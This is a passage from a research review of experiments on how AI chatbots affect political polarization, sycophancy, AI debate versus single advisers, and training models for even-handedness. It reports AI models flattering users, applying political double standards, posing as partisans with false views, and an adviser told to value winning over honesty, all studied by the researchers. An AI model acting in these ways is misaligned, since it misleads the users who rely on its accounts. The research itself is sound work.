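Several of the results fit this account. Arguments for and against a person's leaning were roughly equally persuasive. If people had just added them up, a chatbot that gave 62% of its arguments in favor should have made them more set in their leaning. They moved the other way, so something must have offset the slant. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more than those who used it less often, as we would expect if users learn from experience to discount the slant. The conversations also contained useful information, because people's answers in tasks with a correct answer were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations.

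Most of this evidence is correlational, though. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that randomly assigning people to a chatbot reveals the effect of being assigned to it, but doesn't by itself reveal the effect of what it said, because users help shape the conversation. For example, someone who is already wavering may draw out more counterarguments and then change their mind for other reasons. Conlon and Schwardmann partly address this by scoring only the chatbot's first reply, which participants couldn't influence because it answered a standard opening message. The gap narrowed less in tasks where that reply was more supportive.

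People may discount a sycophantic chatbot's agreement out of habit, without thinking of it as bias. Participants in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased, which seems at odds with discounting their agreement. But participants also called disagreeable chatbots highly biased and still shifted toward those chatbots' views, so what people say about a chatbot's bias is a poor guide to how they respond to it.

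### Why the result may not carry over to politics

Only a few of the thirty decisions were at all political. In one, people rated a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. In others, they decided how much of a prize to redistribute from a contest's winner to its loser, and what payment they would accept to give up a carbon offset. None of them involved a person's party or identity.

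People also formed their leanings on the spot, often about problems they had never seen before. Someone who leans toward sending a stranger $2 has no history of defending that choice and no reason to distrust people who would send nothing. These users are therefore more like the two doctors reading the same test result than like people who disagree about whether climate scientists are honest.

Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may be more harmful where identity is at stake, citing the political experiments and research on personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. But Conlon and Schwardmann note that this research compared a sycophantic AI with one designed to avoid sycophancy,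 so we don't know whether people would have done better without any AI.

The choice of model probably matters less. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the 60 opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. They found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024. Telling the chatbot that it was part of a study made no clear difference to its replies.

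### Ordinary assistants on political questions

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) comes closer to testing how an ordinary assistant affects political disagreement. The researchers had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six popular models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals on topics such as taxes, energy, voting and how chatbots should behave, and the rest chatted about travel. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone, and they encouraged participants to treat the model as a discussion partner. Conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average.

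Among people who discussed US political issues, 44% said the conversation had changed their views. Yet the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican hardly changed, growing by 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 10, well within what chance would produce (p = 0.71). The overall spread of opinion on those issues (the standard deviation) increased by 0.11, which wasn't clearly larger than the increase in the group that chatted about travel (p = 0.07).

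Hewitt and colleagues compared their results with those of earlier *deliberative polls* on the same proposals. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. Those polls had narrowed the gap between the parties by 0.31 points. Their participants were different people from those in the chatbot experiment and spent far longer on the issues, so we can't tell which part of the process made the difference.

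The chatbots did move average opinion in similar directions to the polls, including within party groups. That may help explain why so many people changed their minds without the gap closing. If Democrats and Republicans both move half a point toward a proposal, they are no closer to each other. An assistant that gives everyone the same useful facts can have this effect.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the convergence in the thirty decision tasks, because the two studies grouped people differently. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned opposite ways on each decision, while Hewitt and colleagues compared the parties. Parties overlap on most proposals, so people on opposite sides of a question could move closer while the party averages stay the same. The increased spread of opinion is weak evidence that this didn't happen. Hewitt and colleagues' data are public, so someone could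 check by regrouping the participants by their initial position on each proposal.

### Chatbots that argue back

Results are more encouraging when researchers tell a chatbot to oppose the user. *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 American adults. The chatbots argued against people's most polarized view on one of four topics, such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. Afterwards, these people held less extreme views than those who had chatted about something nonpolitical.

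Hruschka and Appel also varied the chatbot's manner. Both versions argued the opposing case, but one was firm and direct, while the other showed more acceptance of other views and asked questions. People who talked to the more receptive version felt warmer toward those who disagreed with them, were readier to recognize the limits of their own knowledge, and were more willing to have such conversations again, with people as well as with AI. So counterarguments reduced disagreement on the issue, and a receptive manner improved how people felt about their opponents. This fits with Costello, Pennycook and Rand's finding that facts accounted for most of the correction of conspiracy beliefs, because they measured belief in a claim rather than dislike of a group.

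In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 469 Americans argue with a chatbot about issues such as voting by mail or oil drilling, in either an adversarial debate or a collaborative discussion. Another 58 wrote an essay without AI. Some people argued for their own view and others had to play devil's advocate. Participants who came back two weeks later did the same task on a new topic.

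People who defended their own view to a chatbot moved 0.20 standard deviations further toward the other side than people who argued against their own view. The difference between how they rated people who agreed and disagreed with them also shrank more, by 0.21. This surprised Zhu and colleagues, because research on classroom debates suggests that playing devil's advocate is the better exercise. But the chatbot always takes the opposing side, so people who defend their own view hear the case against it, while people who play devil's advocate hear the case for what they already believe. For example, someone who opposes voting by mail and plays devil's advocate has to argue for it while the chatbot fluently explains why it is a bad idea.

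For people defending their own view, debate and discussion did not differ significantly in their effects, although Zhu and colleagues had expected debate to backfire. For people playing devil's advocate, discussion reduced the gap between their ratings of the two sides by 0.26 standard deviations more than debate did.

The comparison with writing an essay is less favorable to AI. People who defended their own view to a chatbot moved 0.43 standard deviations further toward the other side than people who did so in an essay, but the chatbot's advantage in improving feelings toward opponents was only marginally significant (p = 0.058). Defending a view to a chatbot also lowered support for democratic norms compared with writing the essay. Among people who played devil's advocate, the chatbot did no better than the essay at shifting positions or improving feelings, and those who used it understood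 the other side's perspective less well right after the task. They became slightly better at taking other people's perspectives in general during the two-week break, but Zhu and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis and had only ten people from the corresponding essay group for comparison.

### Meeting a simulated opponent

Other experiments directly target affective polarization. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot played a typical member of the other party. In one of the paper's five studies, 500 people spent ten minutes asking GPT-4o, in this role, what the other party thinks about environmental policy. Afterwards they rated that party 4.3 points more warmly than before on a scale from 0 to 100. The study had no control group, so some of the increase could come from participants answering the same question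 twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

A second study, of 679 Democrats, did have control groups. Some participants talked to a simulated Republican, some debated cats and dogs with a chatbot, and others played the video game Space Invaders. Those who talked to the simulated Republican rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 on average, while both other groups averaged 17. This is a large difference, although 29 is still far from a friendly rating.

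Correcting a false impression seems to be part of the reason. Many Democrats thought the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly products, but the average Republican moderately supports them. The simulated Republican also understated this support, scoring 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.7 for real Republicans. But it was closer to the truth than most Democrats' guesses, so talking to it made those guesses more accurate. People whose guesses improved more also warmed more, but this is again only a correlation.

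The warmth faded quickly. In a study of 1,104 Democrats, five minutes with the simulated Republican raised warmth by almost 10 points compared with the chat about cats and dogs. A week later the difference was 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero. In an analysis based on people's rank order, which handles the many ratings near zero better, about a fifth of the effect remained. By contrast, the reduction in conspiracy beliefs that Costello, Pennycook and Rand measured lasted at least two months. Perhaps people remember the answer to a specific argument, while everyday politics soon renews their dislike of the other party.

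The conversations also had a small effect on behavior. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked 1,069 people to choose between spending three minutes talking to a real member of the other party and spending them contemplating their own death. Among those who had discussed immigration with a simulated opponent, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had chatted about cats and dogs. This is stronger evidence than a warmth rating because people had to go through with their choice.

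### Allies who disagree and opponents who agree

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, suspected that people learn little from an opponent who disagrees with them because they expect the disagreement. They had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans state a position on an issue they cared about and discuss it with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The chatbot posed as a Democrat or a Republican and shared or opposed the person's position. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk to a chatbot posing as a Republican who also opposed them.

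They measured affective polarization as the difference between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other. It averaged 47.5 points before the conversations. The table shows the effect of each chatbot compared with one that posed as an ally and agreed:

| Chatbot's role | Affective polarization | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opponent who agrees | −5.3 | Warmer toward the other party |
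| Ally who disagrees | −3.1 | Cooler toward their own party |
| Opponent who disagrees | −3.0 | Warmer toward the other party |

Kim and colleagues are cautious about the result in the last row because the effect disappeared when they looked only at people who had correctly recognized the chatbot's position. In the second row, the conversation reduced affective polarization mostly by making people like their own party less, without making them like the other party much more, so a fall in affective polarization isn't always good news.

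People also came to see the parties as closer together on the issue, especially after meeting an opponent who agreed with them. People's own positions on the issue didn't change. When Kim and colleagues surveyed them again at least four weeks later, almost all the effects had disappeared.

The study had no group without a political chatbot, so the conversation with an agreeing ally is the only baseline. If that conversation made people more polarized, the other chatbots would look better than they were. The agreeing Republican chatbot may also have misled people, because it expressed whatever view the participant held, whether or not many Republicans share it. Someone who concludes from this that Republicans mostly agree with them may dislike Republicans less because of a false belief. A company that offered such a chatbot would be deceiving its users. Kim and colleagues present the chatbot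 as a way to study what changes people's attitudes, not as a treatment to put into use.

### Which experiments say most about ordinary use

The experiments differ most in what the chatbot was supposed to do and what the researchers compared it with:

| Experiment | Chatbot's role | Compared with | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rathje and colleagues, no instructions | Ordinary assistant | Chat about pets | No significant rise in political extremity |
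| Hewitt and colleagues | Ordinary assistant | Chat about travel | No change in the gap between parties |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary assistant | No chat | Convergence, mostly on nonpolitical choices |
| Hruschka and Appel | Argues back | Nonpolitical chat | Less extreme political views |
| Zhu and colleagues | Argues an assigned side | Essay without AI | No overall advantage in feelings toward opponents |
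| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Plays a typical opponent | Chat about pets, or a game | More warmth, mostly gone within a week |
| Kim and colleagues | Plays an ally or opponent | An ally who agrees | Less dislike, gone within a month |

Only the studies in the first two rows used something like an ordinary assistant and also measured political views. Neither found good evidence that such an assistant drives people apart or brings them together. The convergence in the third row is supported by the strongest comparison, but it may not extend to abortion or immigration. The best guess is that, on political issues, a single conversation with an ordinary assistant barely changes the gap between camps.

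Using chats about pets and travel as a baseline is probably not a serious weakness. In the study with Space Invaders, people who had chatted about cats and dogs felt almost exactly as warm toward Republicans as people who had played the game. At least for warmth, talking to an AI about an unrelated topic seems to have the same effect as not talking to one.

A bigger limitation is that none of these experiments compared an assistant with what people might otherwise turn to with a political question, such as a web search, a partisan news channel or a friend who votes as they do. An assistant that leaves opposing camps as far apart as before could still be an improvement if the alternative would have pushed them further apart.

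It is also unclear whether people would choose the chatbots that reduce polarization. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants preferred agreeable chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to talk to them. Those who met an ally who disagreed or an opponent who agreed found the conversation less satisfying. Lira Luttges and colleagues found that people disliked the prospect of a three-minute conversation with a simulated opponent about as much as five minutes of contemplating their own death. For a human opponent, the equivalent was nearly ten minutes.

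The demand for agreement seems to have a limit. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower than the ordinary one for both usefulness and enjoyment. People may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them to one that challenges them, but already get about as much agreement as they want from ordinary chatbots.

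## The case for giving users both sides

An assistant could give users the strongest arguments against their view, point out the assumption on which the two sides differ, and leave the conclusion to them, without either correcting or agreeing with them. This wouldn't rely on the assistant's judgment of who is right, which will sometimes be wrong.

Showing users both sides might also make them think harder. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) argue that when a chatbot gives a single, finished answer in an authoritative voice, users stop comparing views for themselves. They propose showing several "personas" with different perspectives at once. They review other people's research and call for tests with users, but don't report any tests of their own.

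The most relevant tests come from research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare this debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

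### Two debaters or one adviser

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran this comparison on COVID-19. They picked 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics from a pool of 650 people in the United States. The skeptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers.

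In each session, a participant gave a first verdict, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser for three rounds, and then gave a final verdict. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with an adviser.

| | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Everyone, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
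| Mainstream, one adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptics, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Skeptics, one adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

People ended up about 10 points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. The advantage was 15 points for people with mainstream views but under 5 for skeptics, and the skeptics' advantage could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Skeptics improved by 7 points with debate, as much as the mainstream group, but they also improved by 5 points with a single adviser.

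We can't tell from these accuracy figures whether debate brought the two camps closer. The camps were about equally accurate both before and after debate, but two people who each judge 70% of the same claims correctly might agree on all of them or on as few as 40%.

### How reliable one adviser has to be

The comparison put the single adviser at a disadvantage. Because one side of any debate is right and the other wrong, Rahman and colleagues made the adviser argue the false side about half the time. They also told it that winning mattered more than absolute honesty and gave it misinformation sources to cite. This is a reasonable test of how people cope with an unreliable adviser, but few people would keep using an assistant that was wrong half the time.

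The paper also gives the results separately for each side the adviser argued:

| Adviser argued | Person's first verdict | Sessions | Correct afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The true side | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| The true side | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| The false side | Right | 140 | 49.3% |
| The false side | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

Taken together, people whose adviser argued the true side were right in 183 of 218 sessions (83.9%). Those whose adviser argued the false side were right in 86 of 230 (37.4%). Rahman and colleagues don't calculate what would happen with a more reliable adviser, but it follows from these figures. If the adviser is right a share *a* of the time, then

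expected accuracy = *a* × 83.9% + (1 − *a*) × 37.4%

This equals the 70.1% that people reached with debate when

*a* = (70.1 − 37.4) / (83.9 − 37.4) = 0.70

Debate is better than a single adviser if the adviser would be right less than about 70% of the time. The break-even point is about 74% for people with mainstream views and 63% for skeptics.

This estimate is rough, with a margin of error running from about 58% to 83%. That range assumes the sessions were independent, although each person took part in several. Rahman and colleagues also didn't randomly assign people to the two formats. All 68 people did the adviser sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from practice and from the selection of more careful judges.

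An assistant instructed to be honest might mislead people less when it made a mistake than one instructed to win. If people were 50% accurate after the honest assistant's mistakes instead of 37%, the break-even point would fall to 59%.

On the other hand, an AI adviser could be more misleading when it chooses a wrong answer itself than when it is assigned one. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) let an AI adviser choose which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the task, and the judges did about as well with it as with a debate, or better. But when it chose wrongly, the judges were less accurate than when researchers had assigned an adviser the wrong answer. If people's accuracy after wrong advice similarly fell, to 25%, the break-even point would rise to 77%. The judges were AI models,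 so the study offers only weak evidence about people.

Despite this uncertainty, the calculation suggests that laying out both sides is more useful when the assistant has good reason to doubt its own answer. Assistants are rarely wrong about whether vaccines do more harm than good, so a direct answer to that question should help people more.

### Protection from bad advice

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided one weakness of the COVID-19 study by using different people for each format. Each participant judged one claim about science or technology, such as the history of supersonic flight. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 80 who talked to a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

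About 20% of people in both the single-adviser and debate groups went from a wrong answer to a right one, but 22.5% went from right to wrong with one adviser, compared with 4% with debate. Rahman and colleagues found something similar among people with mainstream views, who went from right to wrong in 22.9% of adviser sessions and 8.6% of debates. Hearing both sides seems to help mainly by protecting people from a persuasive adviser who is wrong.

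In the newer study, the debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve, and with groups this small the 9-point gap in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also deliberately chose unfamiliar subjects on which people had weak beliefs. Someone with no stake in the history of supersonic flight may be more willing to listen to the other side than someone arguing about abortion.

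Hearing both sides is less useful as protection when an adviser who is wrong isn't convincing. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people answered questions about a story they couldn't read. They were right 78% of the time with AI debaters and 80% with a single AI adviser, which was not a significant difference. AI systems at the time were bad at defending wrong answers, so the single adviser was probably less likely to mislead people than a current model would be.

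Debate isn't necessarily fair either. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that an argument's style alone could shift people's verdicts by about 9 points, whichever side was right. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which used AI judges, found that models argue better for positions they already hold. That could help users when the model is right, but if the model leans toward one party, its account of both sides may favor that party.

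### Bringing out the disputed assumption

Two debaters can exchange evidence for three rounds without mentioning the background belief that makes people interpret that evidence differently. An assistant could make that belief explicit in several ways.

An assistant could begin by turning the user's assertion into a question. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested how phrasing affects sycophancy in GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 40 questions without clear answers, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and reworded each as a statement, a belief or a firm conviction. AI graders found almost no sycophancy in replies to the questions. Replies to the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy, and the scores rose as the user sounded more certain.

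Dubois and colleagues found that having a model rewrite the user's assertion as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Rewriting worked best when a separate model did it, so that the answering model saw only the question. But the topics were hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and the study didn't test how the answers affected people. Rewriting could also remove a disputed assumption that the answer needs to address, so the assistant should keep a record of the assumption and come back to it.

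A second approach is to ask users what they would expect to see if their claim were false. This is an everyday way of asking for a likelihood. If two users answer differently, the assistant has found where they disagree.

The assistant can explain what the evidence would mean if the researchers were honest and what it would mean if they weren't, rather than giving one verdict. The user can then see how much the conclusion depends on their belief about the researchers' honesty, without having to give up that belief.

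Ghosh and colleagues propose having several voices present these alternatives, but that may not persuade people any better than a list. Carro and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a debate among AI personas changed people's beliefs no more than ordinary search results did, though the debate did offer some protection to people with a strong tendency toward confirmation bias.

All of this depends on the assistant finding the right assumption. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find such assumptions in their own forecasts. Models forecast 59 college basketball games and 15 other events many times each. A *crux* was a factual question on which the forecasts differed and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. When asked in advance to name the cruxes, the models did worse than a random shuffle of the same questions.

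For one game, a model predicted that free throws would be a crux. The forecasts actually differed on points such as how many turnovers one team had forced in an earlier game. Part of the problem may be that the predictions were too general. Cruxes could also be easier to predict in political disputes, because people on both sides have written at length about why they disagree. Still, an assistant probably shouldn't trust its first guess about what a dispute depends on. Reber and colleagues recommend generating many answers and comparing them, at least for important decisions.

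Looking for the crux can also help two AI systems settle a dispute. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models that disagreed on expert-level questions look for the crux together, and allowed either to change its answer. Weaker AI models then judged the result and were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. Some of this gain probably came from the two models agreeing, which left the judge with little to decide. If so, the result also supports having an assistant resolve the question itself and give the user an answer.

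### A question about burglary, step by step

Take the resident who thinks burglary is out of control, and that police reports fell by 10% only because victims have given up calling.

The assistant first turns this into a question about whether burglary in the city has risen or fallen. It then asks what the resident would expect to see if burglary had fallen. The answer would naturally be fewer police reports. But the resident also expects fewer reports if burglary has risen, because victims have given up reporting it. On that view, the drop in reports is almost no evidence either way, so the resident needs other evidence to show that things are getting worse.

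Next, the assistant shows how much depends on the share of victims who call the police. Suppose half of all burglaries were reported last year and the police recorded 1,000, which means there were 2,000 in total. This year the police recorded 900:

| Share of burglaries reported this year | Burglaries this year | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1,800 | 10% fall |
| 45% | 2,000 | No change |
| 40% | 2,250 | 12.5% rise |

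Burglary rose only if the share of burglaries reported to the police fell from 50% to less than 45%. The assistant can give the same table to the resident who credits the new mayor with the drop. The two residents may have opposite opinions of the mayor, but they can now see that they disagree about this share. A survey could estimate it by asking households whether they had a burglary and whether they told the police.

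If no such survey exists, the assistant can give the best arguments on each side about the number. Slow police responses might discourage victims from calling, while insurers that require a police report would encourage them. The assistant could also quote a real critic of the mayor who thinks burglary fell. Kim and colleagues found that people who had met an ally who disagreed with them still saw their own party as further from their position on the issue at least four weeks later, after the other effects had faded. Learning that allies disagree might make it easier for people to change their minds without feeling disloyal, although participants' own positions didn't change in that study.

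Even if people agreed that burglary fell, they could still disagree about whether the mayor deserves the credit. That depends on a further assumption: what would have happened under a different mayor. Comparing trends in similar cities nearby would be a good first test of that assumption.

### When the evidence is lopsided

Giving both sides equal space can mislead people when most of the evidence is on one side. Suppose there are ten independent and equally good studies of whether a vaccine causes an illness. One supports the claim, with a likelihood ratio of 3, and nine count against it, each with a ratio of 1/3. The combined ratio is

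3 × (1/3)⁹ = 1/6,561

which is overwhelming evidence against the claim. An assistant that presents the best study from each side gives a combined ratio of 3 × 1/3 = 1. A user who takes these two studies as a fair sample won't change their mind at all.

The COVID-19 study gives some idea of how much harm this false balance does. Among people with mainstream views who started out wrong, 78% changed to the right answer when a single adviser argued for it, but only about 43% did so after a debate, a figure calculated from the paper's percentages. Among those who started out right, about 13% switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 9% after an adviser had argued for the right one. So when the answer is known, the main harm of presenting both sides seems to be that fewer people correct their mistakes. These comparisons have the same weaknesses as the break-even estimate, and the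 first is based on only 40 adviser sessions.

An assistant can reduce this problem by describing the balance of evidence before it gives the arguments. In the vaccine example, it would say that nine of ten studies found no link, then explain the argument based on the tenth and why the others outweigh it. The user still hears the opposing argument, but the assistant is no longer neutral. It has to judge which questions have lopsided evidence, and people with opposed politics may not accept its judgment.

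### Effort and mixed evidence

Presenting both sides also requires more time and effort from users. The sessions in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes per claim, and the participants were paid. Most people who want to check something they heard on the news won't spend that long.

The assistant can spare users much of the effort by supplying the opposing arguments itself. Having people argue against their own view worked less well in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Offering them a bonus for it didn't improve their feelings toward the other side, although it did help them understand its perspective. The burglary table takes less than a minute to read. But a short answer also removes some of the mental effort that Ghosh and colleagues want to restore, so there is a trade-off between getting people to use the assistant and getting them to think.

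A more basic objection is that mixed evidence drove Alice and Bob apart, so an assistant that gives users one study on each side would repeat their situation. But both camps in the COVID-19 study became more accurate after debates, so hearing conflicting arguments doesn't have to make either side worse informed. One reason may be that the debaters challenged each other's evidence, whereas Alice and Bob had to interpret two studies on their own. Similarly, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* suggests that opposing views on social media can polarize people who encounter them passively, while discussing those views with a chatbot may help people reconsider.

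Pointing out the disputed assumption should help most when both sides accept some evidence about it, such as the survey of experts that would nearly end Alice and Bob's dispute. If two people disagree about whether the experts are honest, and trust none of the same sources on that question, the assistant may explain their disagreement without reducing it.

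## Whose standard an assistant should use to judge evidence

An assistant that doesn't adopt the user's likelihoods has to get likelihoods from somewhere else. For example, to tell the two residents what a 10% fall in burglary reports means, it needs an estimate of how often victims call the police. If no survey has measured this, the assistant has to choose whose estimate to trust, and a user may fairly ask why it chose that one.

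In the formal models, two people who accept the same likelihood ratio can't move in opposite directions, which is a reason for an assistant to use the same likelihoods for everyone. But the models don't specify which likelihoods to use. Agreement alone isn't enough to identify the best standard, because an assistant can narrow a gap just as much by convincing both people of something false, as in the example of Alice and Bob.

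### Expert consensus

The obvious candidate for the standard is the consensus of people who study the question. They have seen more of the evidence than most users, and their colleagues have reasons to look for their mistakes, so their likelihoods should be more accurate on average. The assistant can also name its sources so users can check them. Most of the experiments on correcting false beliefs used this standard in some form. The one on economic policy, for example, counted a belief as mistaken if most academic economists reject it.

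But this standard assumes that the experts are trustworthy, which some users dispute. If someone thinks climate scientists would announce a consensus whether or not warming is real, they will think an assistant that relies on those scientists has taken a side. The scientists may still be right, but the assistant has to give reasons to trust them that don't assume they are trustworthy, such as past predictions that anyone can compare with the temperature record.

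Expertise also does not settle questions of values. Economists can estimate how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, but they have no special authority on how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for higher pay.

### The user's own standards

Another approach is to apply the user's own standard consistently. Suppose a man dismisses a study that supports gun control because it compared only six states, then cites a study against gun control that compared four. The assistant can point out that his objection also rules out the study he cited, without deciding how many states a good study needs. He can't easily call this partisan, since the standard is his. The method also directly counters motivated reasoning, especially if the assistant asks what makes a study good before revealing any findings.

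But it only catches double standards. Alice and Bob already apply one rule to every study, and they still end up 75 points apart. A person who thinks all official statistics are fake can apply that belief consistently.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

AI models also apply double standards. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) give an example from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. When asked to criticize Islam, the model declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a short critique of particular laws and movements, but when asked to criticize Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm. A user who saw only one of these answers might find nothing wrong with it.

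To measure this, Phan and colleagues wrote 50 pairs of topics that play similar roles on the left and the right, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. They had models argue for and against each topic, and an AI judge gave two scores. *Sentiment consistency* checks whether the two answers in a pair differ in wording or emphasis, such as when only one includes caveats. *Helpfulness consistency* rates how fully each answer does what the user asked. A model needs to do well on both, because it could do well on the first by hedging about everything and on the second by adopting whatever slant the request invites.

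They then trained Qwen3-14B, a small model with public weights, on about 1,000 prompts. For half of the training, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic, and Qwen earned the most reward for helpful answers midway between the two. The other half rewarded direct, substantive help. GPT-5.5 judged the results. The last column of the table shows results from a separate test published by Anthropic that pairs requests from opposing sides and checks whether a model treats them comparably.

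| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Anthropic's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

A small model with this training did better than every leading model tested, so the double standards seem fairly easy to reduce. The second column averages the scores of individual answers without comparing them, so it is less informative than its name suggests. A model that fully helped the left and refused the right would score 50%, the same as a model that half-helped everybody. Anthropic's test compares the two sides, so the rise from 82% to 98% is better evidence of equal treatment.

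The definition of balance comes from Gemini. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if Gemini's left-leaning answers were milder than its right-leaning ones, the trained model would learn a slanted midpoint. They haven't tried the method with examples that people wrote and labeled.

An assistant should also apply the same standards to evidence on both sides, but it often shouldn't treat their conclusions as equally sound. Two studies with the same method deserve the same criticism whatever they found. But an assistant shouldn't be as sympathetic to the claim that vaccines cause autism as to the claim that they don't. Phan and colleagues expect their training to change how a model handles contested positions while leaving consensus positions alone, but they also say that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus. Someone should check whether the trained model still gives plain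 answers where the evidence strongly favors one side.

### Answers that both sides approve

The standard could also come from the public. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral answer as one that people on both sides of an issue approve of as much as possible, and about equally. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other answer would raise one side's average approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' average approval, which they call the point of *maximum equal approval*.

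Suppose one answer scores 0.74 with conservatives and 0.48 with liberals, a second scores 0.68 and 0.69, and a third scores 0.60 and 0.61. The second is the neutral one, because the first is on the frontier but lopsided, and the third is even-handed but scores lower than the second with both sides.

Stray and colleagues defend this definition by pointing out that a mediator stays neutral to keep the trust of both parties. They think a source that everybody trusts is better than rival sources that each have the trust of one camp. They also prefer their definition to a rule that an assistant must never change anyone's political views. An assistant that followed this rule would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind.

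To test the idea, the researchers chose 20 policy issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and immigration, and found ten Reddit posts on each, ranging from neutral questions to angry ones. Five models answered every post in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side, and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on the trade-offs.

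Stray and colleagues recruited 7,434 Americans, who each gave their own position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. For each answer, they rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 ratings. The researchers converted these to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), on which 0.75 means "agree".

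| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
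| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answer came closest to the definition of neutrality on 60% of the issues. It scored only about 0.06 lower with each side than an answer in that side's favor, so people might well keep using a balanced assistant even when a partisan one is available.

"High approval" is generous, though. A score of 0.68 falls a little short of "agree", and 0.60 is closer to the midpoint. Some issues were also much harder than the averages suggest. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when they got the balanced answer instead of one that took their side. Some people object to hearing the other side at all, such as the participant who wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" after reading the balanced answer on school vouchers.

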